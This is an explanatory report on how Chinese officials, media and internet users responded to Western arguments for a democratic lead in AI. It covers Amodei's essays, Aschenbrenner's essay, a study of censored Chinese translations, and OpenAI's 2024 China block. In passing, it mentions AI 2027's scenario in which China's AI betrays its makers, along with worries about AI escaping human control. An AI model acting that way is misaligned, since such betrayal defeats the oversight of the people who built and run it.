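# How China has responded to Western AI leaders who call for a democratic lead in AI

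## The argument for a democratic lead and the Chinese voices that answered it

Several of the American companies and writers best known for warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous also argue that democracies must build and keep more capable AI than China's government has, for the sake of both security and safety. This is the democratic lead argument. The most prominent of them is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, have made versions of the same argument. From 2024 to late 2026, a wide range of people in China answered it, from ministry spokespeople and state journalists to engineers and users of online forums. Many of the answers rest on a containment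 reading, the view that Western arguments about AI safety are a means of holding back China's development.

Much of the dispute is about compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best chips. US export controls, which began in Donald Trump's first term and were widened by the Biden administration, restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which lets a company learn from a rival's system without repeating all the research behind it. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

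### From powerful AI to a coalition of democracies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI might do in medicine, mental health and poor countries, but its few paragraphs on geopolitics contain the whole argument for a democratic lead. The argument starts from a forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though Amodei allowed that it might take much longer. He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. The machines that trained it could then run millions of copies, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

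The dates have held up fairly well for AI forecasts. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who was US deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, expected such systems by 2027. A month later, in a statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic said they could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably be enough.

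Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that a state would use a country of geniuses to speed up the economy and science, and probably also to control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence. By June 2026 he was suggesting that, of a hundred million virtual geniuses, ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research, and so on. A country three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei and Pottinger added that the gains would probably compound, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be far stronger for decades.

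This step most needs an argument, and it gets little. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". How does a marginal advantage in models become military domination, and why should manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics matter less? Amodei himself had given grounds for this doubt. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he listed limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and remarked that an air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Likewise, ten million virtual drone engineers would still need factories. He would presumably reply that intelligence finds ways around such limits in time, as he argued there about science. But his argument then depends a good deal on how long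 that takes, and the comparison with the Marines does not settle that.

The next premise is that it matters which kind of government develops advanced AI first. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thought it would do the opposite, since autocrats rely on propaganda and surveillance, and AI improves both. He feared that authoritarian states would overpower democracies and that they would use AI against their own people. At Paris, Anthropic put the first of these fears at the top of its list, warning that authoritarian countries might use AI to establish global military dominance. The premise does not require that democracies can always be trusted with AI. By 2026 Amodei was also asking for a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and for limits on the government's bulk purchases of personal data, because an elected government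 could use the same technology against its citizens.

From these premises Amodei argued for an "entente strategy", a term he credited to a forthcoming paper by the American research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy (the carrot). The offer resembled Washington's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to take the bargain and "give up competing with democracies". The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991". That phrase was unlikely to reassure readers in Beijing, because the Communist Party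 has long taught the Soviet collapse of that year as a warning.

Amodei and Pottinger turned the strategy into advice for the incoming Trump administration. They wanted it to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips, to track exports of AI hardware, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and its closest partner countries. Sceptics had warned that other countries would simply buy Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger answered that Huawei's best chips were substantially worse than Nvidia's, and that China seemed to be struggling to meet even its own demand. They quoted the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, who expected the restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chip manufacturing. Anthropic has kept this emphasis. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company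 before the US Senate, told senators that the single point they should take away was about access to advanced AI chips.

### Why people who feared a race came to want a lead

People who worry about AI safety, including Amodei, had warned for years against racing because it tends to make rivals skimp on precautions. In early 2025, Schneider asked him how he had come to support export controls despite that concern. Amodei answered that the danger lies in an even race. If the United States and China were level at every stage, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. People would object to any American law restraining AI on the grounds that China would then jump ahead, and Amodei thought that objection "absolutely correct". But a country two years ahead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. He did not think a lead of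 more than two years was feasible.

Democracies can get such a margin by moving faster or by slowing China down. Moving faster uses up the time that the lead is supposed to provide. Export controls matter so much to the argument because they widen the gap without making developers at home less careful. But this also means that the safety plan works by holding China back, and Chinese critics who read it as containment are right about that. They disagree with Amodei about the motive and about whether the six months would ever be used for safety.

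Amodei argued against relying on an agreement with Beijing instead of a democratic lead, because one law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China. He thought cooperation was worth attempting but doubted it would achieve much. Treaties might make things "10% safer", and he would welcome that gain. He thought only very strong evidence that AI threatened civilisation could bring two rival powers to stop, and in early 2025 he did not think such evidence existed. He had also heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when the US government sent a delegation to talk about AI safety, though he said he had not been part of it.

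Max Tegmark, a physicist in the safety community who had campaigned for a pause in AI development, rejected the entente. In an essay calling it a delusion, he argued that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. Bauschard asked how China would react to an American attempt at overwhelming advantage. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh every other source of national power. That last question is awkward for Amodei because he shares the worry behind it. The six months are meant partly for dealing with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. If six months are too few, the leading country would just be the first to lose control.

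It is also unclear whether the United States has a two-year lead to use. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called the export controls "incredibly successful" and attributed the closeness of Chinese models to talented staff, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk discussion, Zhang, Zakaria and colleagues judged K3 less capable than Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking. But Aqib Zakaria said that K3 had shattered the illusion of an America pulling further and further ahead. A smaller lead leaves less time for caution, and the argument's two aims, security and safety, begin to compete for that time.

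Amodei has insisted that he does not want to keep the benefits of AI from China. In a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his January 2025 essay, he wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance. He told Schneider that an American company could keep a powerful model on its own servers and rent it to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or energy, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. In the long run he wanted some form of international governance, which the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. He thought that crushing adversaries would not even work. He had no quarrel with Chinese people and would have been glad to hire DeepSeek's engineers. He said his view would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path.

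There is no reason to doubt that he means this, but China would be renting the models, so it would have the medicine and the energy only for as long as American companies and the American government allowed. The terms have also varied. In the interview, China gets the peaceful uses through trade, while in *Machines of Loving Grace* the full benefits go to adversaries that stop competing. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which of the two was being offered.

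The core of the position has not changed since. In November 2026, two months after calling on the industry to slow down, Amodei (2026) still wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety without loosening export controls, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

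### China's declared position

The Chinese government's official position is that no single country should lead in AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026), in *Full text*, the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for open source, AI that is always under human control, an important role for the United Nations and help for developing countries. He also asked other states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese officials regularly make about American export controls. China has paired this position with a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement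 the day before Xi spoke, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Reading the Chinese sources

Xi's speech is about as authoritative as a Chinese source can be, but it still leaves a lot open to interpretation. In the discussion by Zhang and colleagues, Irene Zhang found its themes consistent with official documents since about 2022. Zhang read it as ideology and a signal of general direction, and doubted that Xi was giving instructions to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that also oversees AI services. Lily Ottinger thought Xi's praise of open source might be meant to reassure Chinese developers that the government was on their side, while Zakaria thought he was warning companies not to close their models. Schneider, who chaired the conversation, recalled Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which promoted open trade within weeks of a campaign of economic pressure on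 South Korea.

The vocabulary can also mislead. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. This may be common ground with Amodei, but Arcesati pointed out that "controllable", a term long used in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati also mentioned media reports that some restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models might be coming, in the same month that Xi recommended open source to the world.

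Ministries are the next most authoritative source. Foreign ministry spokespeople answer journalists' questions at regular briefings, often with stock phrases such as "technological hegemony", the official term for American use of a technological lead to dominate other countries. Their answers are good evidence of what the government is prepared to say on the record, but poor evidence of what it will do about AI, which other agencies regulate. The commerce ministry, by contrast, administers China's export controls and its blacklist of foreign companies. Its published orders have legal force, though its spokespeople's criticisms of American measures do not.

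The Party's newspapers are further removed from decisions, some more than others. The Central Committee of the Communist Party publishes *People's Daily*, whose editorials and some of whose pen-named commentaries on foreign affairs come close to a considered Party line, though signed articles by outside academics do not. *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, is more combative and has an English edition for foreigners. It often just repeats the official line. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, repeated Xi's four points in nearly his own words and added that companies and experts at home and abroad had responded well. Such an article confirms the official wording and not much else. At other times the paper's writers go well beyond anything a ministry has said, and quoting them as "China" is then a mistake.

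Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, comments on trade and technology disputes in a knowing, informal tone. Foreign reporters watch it because its writers sometimes seem to have heard from officials before any ministry has spoken publicly. An attack there on an American company may be a hint of action to come, a test of the reaction, or only commentary, and outsiders usually can't tell which until an agency acts. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, is more useful for understanding the views of China's research establishment, particularly on whether foreign restrictions do harm or merely encourage domestic substitutes.

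State commentary does not always reflect policy, even when its writers are sincere, because different bodies publish it for different audiences and most of the writers have no part in the decisions. A written measure with a date and an agency to enforce it is better evidence of policy.

Commercial technology media, such as 36Kr and Synced, depend on readers and advertising. Their staff translate and summarise American essays quickly, sometimes within a day, so they are the best guide to what people in the Chinese industry read and how headlines presented it. But Chinese rules reserve original political reporting for licensed outlets, most of them state-owned, and editors know which subjects bring trouble. They can print Amodei's views on chips, but can hardly print his case against authoritarian government at length. When Amodei told Schneider that his concern was with China's form of government,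 Schneider joked that the interview was now certain not to go viral there. Readers who don't see that concern are left with an American businessman who wants China to have fewer chips, which may explain some of the appeal of the containment reading.

WeChat, the messaging service that most Chinese adults use, also hosts public accounts, which anyone from a ministry to a single blogger can run. A popular article there has reached many readers, but its readership doesn't show how many agreed with it. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site with many educated and technical users, and its replies can be long and well informed. Weibo is more like X, with short posts and a list of trending topics that both the company and the authorities adjust.

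All three are weak evidence of public opinion. Platforms delete posts and close accounts, users know they are registered under their real identities, and officials organise some of the favourable comment. The pressure is also uneven, since nobody gets into trouble for insulting an American company, while defending American chip controls is risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hundred users have views on Amodei and are evenly split. If nine in ten of his sympathisers stay silent or lose their posts, and only one in ten of his critics does, a visitor will find 45 hostile comments and 5 friendly ones. The page would look much the same if the public really were nine to one against him. An outsider can therefore learn very little from hostile comments on these sites about how many people share them, though the comments do show which objections are circulating and how people put them.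 A post that departs from the official line is more informative, because the writer had a reason to keep quiet, and so is a technical argument from an engineer whose name and employer are known.

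## Situational Awareness and three later essays in the Chinese technology press

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, after he raised concerns about security, according to a course page from Aalborg University. He published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June, four months before Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, would arrive as soon as 2027, and that superintelligence, or AI much smarter than any human, would follow shortly. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund that would bet on the same thesis.

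### Aschenbrenner's plan for winning

Aschenbrenner set out his case about China in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thought superintelligence would amount to billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He illustrated the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leader's sensors and drones could find and disable those weapons first.

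Aschenbrenner answered the objection that virtual engineers need real factories by saying that robots would run the factories and build more of them. But the Gulf War only shows what happens when one army already has much better equipment in the field, not that a year's lead in software would produce that equipment in time, which is the disputed step. He conceded that many frictions could slow this down, but then set them aside.

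Aschenbrenner thought China was still in the race, although many people in the field in 2024 believed that export controls had taken it out. Chinese factories could already make chips with the same generation of technology as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that an equivalent Nvidia chip gave only two to three times as much performance for the money as Huawei's Ascend 910B. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in ten years China had built about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. He also thought China could steal the algorithms, because the security of American labs was trivial to defeat. He still praised the export controls, but his most urgent demand was to lock down the labs, whereas Amodei puts chips first.

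Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it could use part of that time to work on safety, an argument Amodei later made too. He thought that with a lead of only two months, it would race ahead regardless. He called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposed that once it was clear America would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence. That promise makes the offer milder than Amodei's entente, which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991", but China would receive the offer only when it could no longer refuse.

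In the next chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation. He wrote that this was mainly a forecast, but he saw no sane alternative. He argued that no startup could keep out Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command what he considered the most powerful weapon ever made, and that competing companies would struggle to agree to use a lead for safety work.

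Within months of Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. It called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). This gave readers in China some reason to treat the essay as more than one man's speculation.

### Four essays and 61 Chinese sources

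*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how mainland Chinese media covered *Situational Awareness* and three later works. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who was last posted to Hong Kong, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. One of the later works, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence. Another, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The most recent is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026.

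Among 61 primary sources, Duff found six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*, 13 on *Situational Awareness* and more than 20 on each of the other two. Some of the articles on *Situational Awareness* appeared about a year after the essay came out, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's fund made news. The fund has managed over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. On the cryptocurrency site ChainCatcher, @giantcutie666 presented the essay as a set of investment ideas and told readers that anyone who had understood it the year before must be rich by now. People who came to Aschenbrenner for investment ideas may not have cared much whether the free world prevailed.

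Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Duff estimated that *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* each probably had over a million readers in total, and that the other two each had hundreds of thousands. On Zhihu, discussions of Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. These are good numbers for long essays about AI risk, but view counts include people who didn't finish an article and count anyone who opened several articles more than once. The audience was mostly readers of technology and financial news. The Paper, a state-owned news site, ran pieces on two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found no other interest from state-affiliated bodies.

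Duff classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning that their writers took no position on the essay. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, which Duff considered a central theme of all four works. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for *The Adolescence of Technology*. These percentages imply that only about four articles on Amodei's essay mentioned the competition, compared with about half of the 19 articles on *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*.

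The difference is probably due in part to how the texts are organized. *AI 2027* is hard to retell without one of its two contestants, though some writers managed it. Amodei's essay covers many dangers in about 19,000 words and discusses China mostly in one section, which is easier to leave out.

### What the translators cut

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sorted the dangers of powerful AI into five groups: AI systems with aims of their own, mass destruction by individuals and small groups, the seizure of power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. China falls mainly under the third, where he described how an autocrat could use AI for autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He then ranked the actors he worried about by severity. He put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because China combined strong AI with an autocratic government and a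 high-tech surveillance state, and had already used AI to repress the Uyghurs. Democracies with advanced AI came second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies, including his own.

He added that the Chinese people were the most likely victims. As a first defence, he proposed not selling the Party chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings.

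Little of this reached Chinese readers in full. One summary that Duff read discussed the misuse of AI to seize power without mentioning the Chinese government. A headhunting firm that translated the essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wallstreetcn, a financial news service, published a nearly complete translation but omitted the paragraph on the Party.

Duff reported that the rest of that translation was intact. But Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), an English version on the investment site Longport, omits more. Unless someone cut the text again for English readers, the editors also removed the item on AI surveillance, a sentence about TikTok as Party propaganda, and the sentences against selling chips to the Party. Amodei still refers to mass surveillance as an item in his list, although that item is missing.

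After the cuts, the ranking is still in order of severity, but it now begins with democracies. Anyone who read only this version of the essay would conclude that the head of Anthropic worried more about democratic governments than about any others.

The editors also left in some surprising passages. They kept Amodei's remarks that China is several years behind in making advanced chips and should get no boost during the critical period, along with the comparison to North Korea. Taiwan remained as an example of a democracy under attack, as did his hope that democratic intelligence services would weaken autocracies from the inside. The editors even kept the suggestion that people may be unable to accept dictatorship once powerful AI exists. Commercial editors can evidently print much of the case against authoritarian government, as long as the text does not connect it to the Party.

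Without that connection, Amodei's argument about chips reads only as a case for containment. Wallstreetcn's editors had produced that reading from his own words, intentionally or not.

### Who made the cuts, and why

Duff thought individual writers and editors had most likely made the omissions without state instructions. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an April 2025 study of nine Chinese items on that scenario, had similarly concluded that writers were avoiding material that might get their accounts closed or worse. The *AI 2027* website stayed open in China without special software, even though the scenario covers a possible coup against the Party. Officials who wanted to suppress the China passages would presumably have blocked the website first. The study's explanation was that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people,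 and most of these posts had hardly any readers.

The cuts also varied a lot from one outlet to another. A central order would probably have made them more uniform, and it would have been unlikely to leave Taiwan among the democracies in Wallstreetcn's translation.

Still, self-censorship is hard to separate from the wishes of the state. If an official phones an editor, outsiders seldom hear of it. The evidence counts against a detailed instruction about these essays, but it does not show that editors would have made the same cuts if they had been free to choose.

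Outlets that republish an article also repeat any cuts its editor made out of caution. The WeChat account AI Era published an article on *AI 2027* within a day of the report's release, with a timeline that left out everything about China. Sina Finance and The Paper then republished the article. Several writers said the report was 76 pages long when it was 71, which suggests they copied from one another. So the number of outlets that omitted the China passages probably overstates how many people decided to remove them.

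Duff also suggested that Chinese readers are more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. This may explain why a short summary would stick to the technology, and perhaps why so few outlets covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is largely about deterrence. It does not explain Wallstreetcn's translation. Its editors kept two full paragraphs on "mirror life", a hypothetical organism whose molecules are reversed, but removed the one paragraph about their own government. Self-censorship is a much better explanation for that cut, and for the phrase "large state entities", which would not make the text more interesting to readers.

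*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* also proposed using censorship to judge how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If the leadership came to see AGI as critical to national security, one would expect it to block foreign forecasts more consistently, impose a more uniform line on domestic discussion and issue its own official messages. In April 2025 there was little sign of this, and Duff found all four essays freely accessible a year later. But this is a weak test, because a government could take AGI very seriously and still not mind some engineers reading American essays about it.

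### Readers who met the China passages

Reader interest looks like an even weaker explanation given the discussion on Zhihu, where China's role was among the topics users most wanted to discuss. A question there about *AI 2027* drew at least 36 answers and about 155,000 views in April 2025. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, users appeared to be working from the English original, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by that user's count, 28 percent of the company were Chinese immigrants. Two others called the forecast half science fiction and suggested it might be meant to influence American policy. Some wanted China to be tougher on the United States, or to take back Taiwan.

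The most interesting objection came from a user called Hu Yiming, who placed the forecast within an "AGI Manhattan" consensus in OpenAI's circles. Hu accepted that AI might advance quickly, but doubted the report's assumptions about how hard it would be to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hu also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors and criticised the report's treatment of China, particularly on semiconductor controls.

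Other writers seem to have hoped that small disguises would get the China material past the censors. On a blog about AGI, Liu Wei recounted how Chinese spies steal an American model and how China's own AI later betrays it, but called the country "East Big". (Liu Wei may live abroad, since the blog is on WordPress, which is hard to use from the mainland.) On the programmers' site Juejin, another author retold the race, the theft and even the part about Taiwan under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It had 24 views two weeks later. On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang left out the rivalry but kept the scenario's line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that it had surely woken up already.

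All these examples concern *AI 2027*. Duff wrote that some sources in the larger sample had also directly addressed the references to China, but quoted none of those sources.

### How sympathetic the coverage was

Duff described the overwhelming pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". The seriousness is clear. AI Era called Amodei gentle and elegant, and a Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers still discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff. But Duff supported the description by citing the 85 percent of sources that were neutral, and neutrality is not sympathy. Summaries and translations are neutral almost by definition. The remaining 15 percent, about nine sources, took a position, and Duff did not report how many of them were favourable.

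It is also unclear what the sympathetic readers were agreeing with. One can believe that AI may escape human control without believing that democracies must therefore lead, and Chinese editors had already separated the two claims. Wallstreetcn's translation kept Amodei's warnings about bioweapons and loss of control, and his general dislike of autocracy, but omitted his claim that the Chinese Communist Party is the greatest danger. Readers could therefore agree with the whole translation without accepting that claim. In one Zhihu thread, where people seem to have read *AI 2027* in full, many rejected its treatment of China. A single thread on a censored site is weak evidence, but it is the nearest thing to a test of how these readers respond to the democratic lead argument.

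Duff's conclusion that technically minded readers in China know about loss of control and take it seriously holds up reasonably well. Duff did not claim that Chinese readers wanted an American lead. The conclusion would be firmer if a second person had also classified the sources, because Duff did the analysis alone and neutral sources are easy to confuse with sympathetic ones. Duff also concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about advanced AI, but that judgement was about the spring of 2026, before the state criticism of August and September.

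The influence of such coverage on policy is less clear. Duff cited research by Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI regulation, on how academics, journalists and company researchers in China interpret foreign debates and use them to help shape rules. Duff suggested that the people who write for AI Era and Synced might influence officials and AI developers in this way, but had no example of a rule that began with one of the four essays.

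Duff also expected the coverage to help in talks between the two countries, because Chinese participants would already know the main Western ideas about AI risk and the discussion could move quickly to practical arrangements. That may well be true for loss of control. But a delegate who knew Amodei only from Wallstreetcn would believe that he put democracies at the top of his list.

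## OpenAI's withdrawal from China and its call for democratic AI

OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, fourteen months before Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, published his own case for a democratic lead in AI, nearly three months before Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Chinese officials who later criticised Amodei's essays said much less about Altman's argument.

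### The block of July 2024

OpenAI did not officially serve China, and the Chinese government had long blocked ChatGPT. The API, which lets software call OpenAI's models, offered a way around both restrictions. TechNode (2024) reported that Chinese companies built their own applications on it and that individuals changed their IP addresses to reach ChatGPT. Late on 24 June 2024, OpenAI began emailing developers to say that their traffic came from a region it did not support and that it would block such traffic from 9 July. Chen reported in *Tech war* that the block covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, and expected it to hurt companies that had built services on OpenAI's models.

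OpenAI gave no specific reason for withdrawing. In *OpenAI blocks access in China*, GZERO Media wrote that no government had forced the company to withdraw and guessed that it was acting as a precaution.

Chinese AI companies responded with discounts and free usage. Baidu offered new customers 50 million free tokens (the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge for use), plus enough extra to match their OpenAI usage. The offer ran for a month, according to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024). On the evening after the emails went out, 01.AI, investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, announced a "Half-Price Replacement Plan". Zhipu promised 150 million free tokens and Tencent 100 million, according to Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*. Alibaba joined in, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush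 to Fill Gap* counted nearly ten other developers with similar offers. China had at least 130 large language models at the time, by one estimate, and far too few paying customers to support them all.

Most of the commentary was optimistic. The internet company Qihoo 360 expected OpenAI's exit to push users towards local models and speed up the Chinese industry, DIGITIMES reported, and a research centre at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus expected it to weed out small, inefficient firms. The *Securities Times*, a financial newspaper in the *People's Daily* group, quoted an insider who said that many Chinese start-ups had only been repackaging OpenAI's models, according to Radio Free Asia (2024), but it expected the block to make Chinese companies do more of their own research.

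Qihoo 360 and the companies giving away tokens stood to gain from the block, so their optimism is unsurprising. The views of small developers who lost their supplier were less prominent. Caixin Global (2024) reported that some had trouble complying, while others who ran their software on servers abroad noticed no immediate difference. The block also had a major exception. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said that customers in Hong Kong could keep using them through Azure. It directed mainland customers to an equivalent service from a Chinese partner, according to *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*.

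Chinese officials seem to have stayed out of the matter when OpenAI blocked access from China. They may have felt badly placed to complain because their own government had blocked ChatGPT.

### Altman in the *Washington Post*

In an article of 25 July 2024, Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat*). He argued that the world had to choose between a future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments kept the technology to themselves and used it to gain power. He wanted stronger safeguards, more infrastructure and an American-led "global coalition of like-minded countries", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024). The day before the article appeared, he told Axios (2024) that the democratic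 world had to win and that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

This is close to the entente that Amodei proposed that October, but with less about military superiority. It also suited OpenAI, because a national effort to build AI infrastructure would mostly help the companies that needed it. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

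OpenAI's email did not explain why Chinese developers were losing access. Altman's article appeared sixteen days after the cutoff, and developers could have read it as the missing explanation, though it is not known whether many did. Any reply to Altman from a Chinese ministry or Party newspaper received no noticeable coverage in English-language news, but Chinese-language sites may well carry untranslated reactions.

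### "CCP-led AI"

OpenAI went much further in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 model had shaken the American industry. In a submission to the Trump administration, which had invited proposals for an AI Action Plan, it described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared the danger of building on its models to that of relying on Huawei. It urged the government to consider banning Chinese models, and said the plan should ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). Amodei writes a lot about the Party in his published essays, but he does not call for a ban on using DeepSeek in them.

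In the same document, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to let AI companies train on copyrighted works and to spare them from state-level AI laws (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). This is a strong example of an American company bringing up China when it is good for business.

The most detailed rebuttal, however, came from an American research group, the Internet Governance Project (2025) at Georgia Tech. It wrote that the Chinese state neither subsidised DeepSeek nor controlled its use, and accused OpenAI of confusing two products: DeepSeek's app, which runs on DeepSeek's own servers, and its open-weight models, which other companies can run on their own machines without sending data to China. OpenAI's strongest point was that Chinese law could compel DeepSeek to hand over user data or cooperate in other ways. That possibility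 is a fair reason to keep the app out of sensitive work, but it doesn't justify calling the company state-controlled now.

It is hard to find a Chinese official who replied. Later charges from OpenAI met with curiosity or indifference. In January 2026 its intelligence team published an assessment of the year since R1. The team judged that America still led in capability, that China had made real progress in deployment and price, and that compute was China's true bottleneck. It also saw Zhipu's stock market listing in Hong Kong as a sign that Beijing was willing to turn AI companies into national infrastructure. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), *OpenAI 内部报告*, repeated this milder form of the state-control charge without objecting. The article added that Zhipu and Huawei had just released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips, and called this quite interesting.

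A month later, OpenAI said that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, and that the model had refused. OpenAI also saw signs of a large, sustained effort by Chinese police to suppress dissent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes a reply in the style of a ministry briefing, in which the speaker was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and saw no basis for it.

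Meanwhile, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. The programme offered to help other governments build data centres, and OpenAI described the result as "democratic AI". One of the first partners was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. It is unclear whether any Chinese commentators remarked on this.

### Why Anthropic drew more of the criticism

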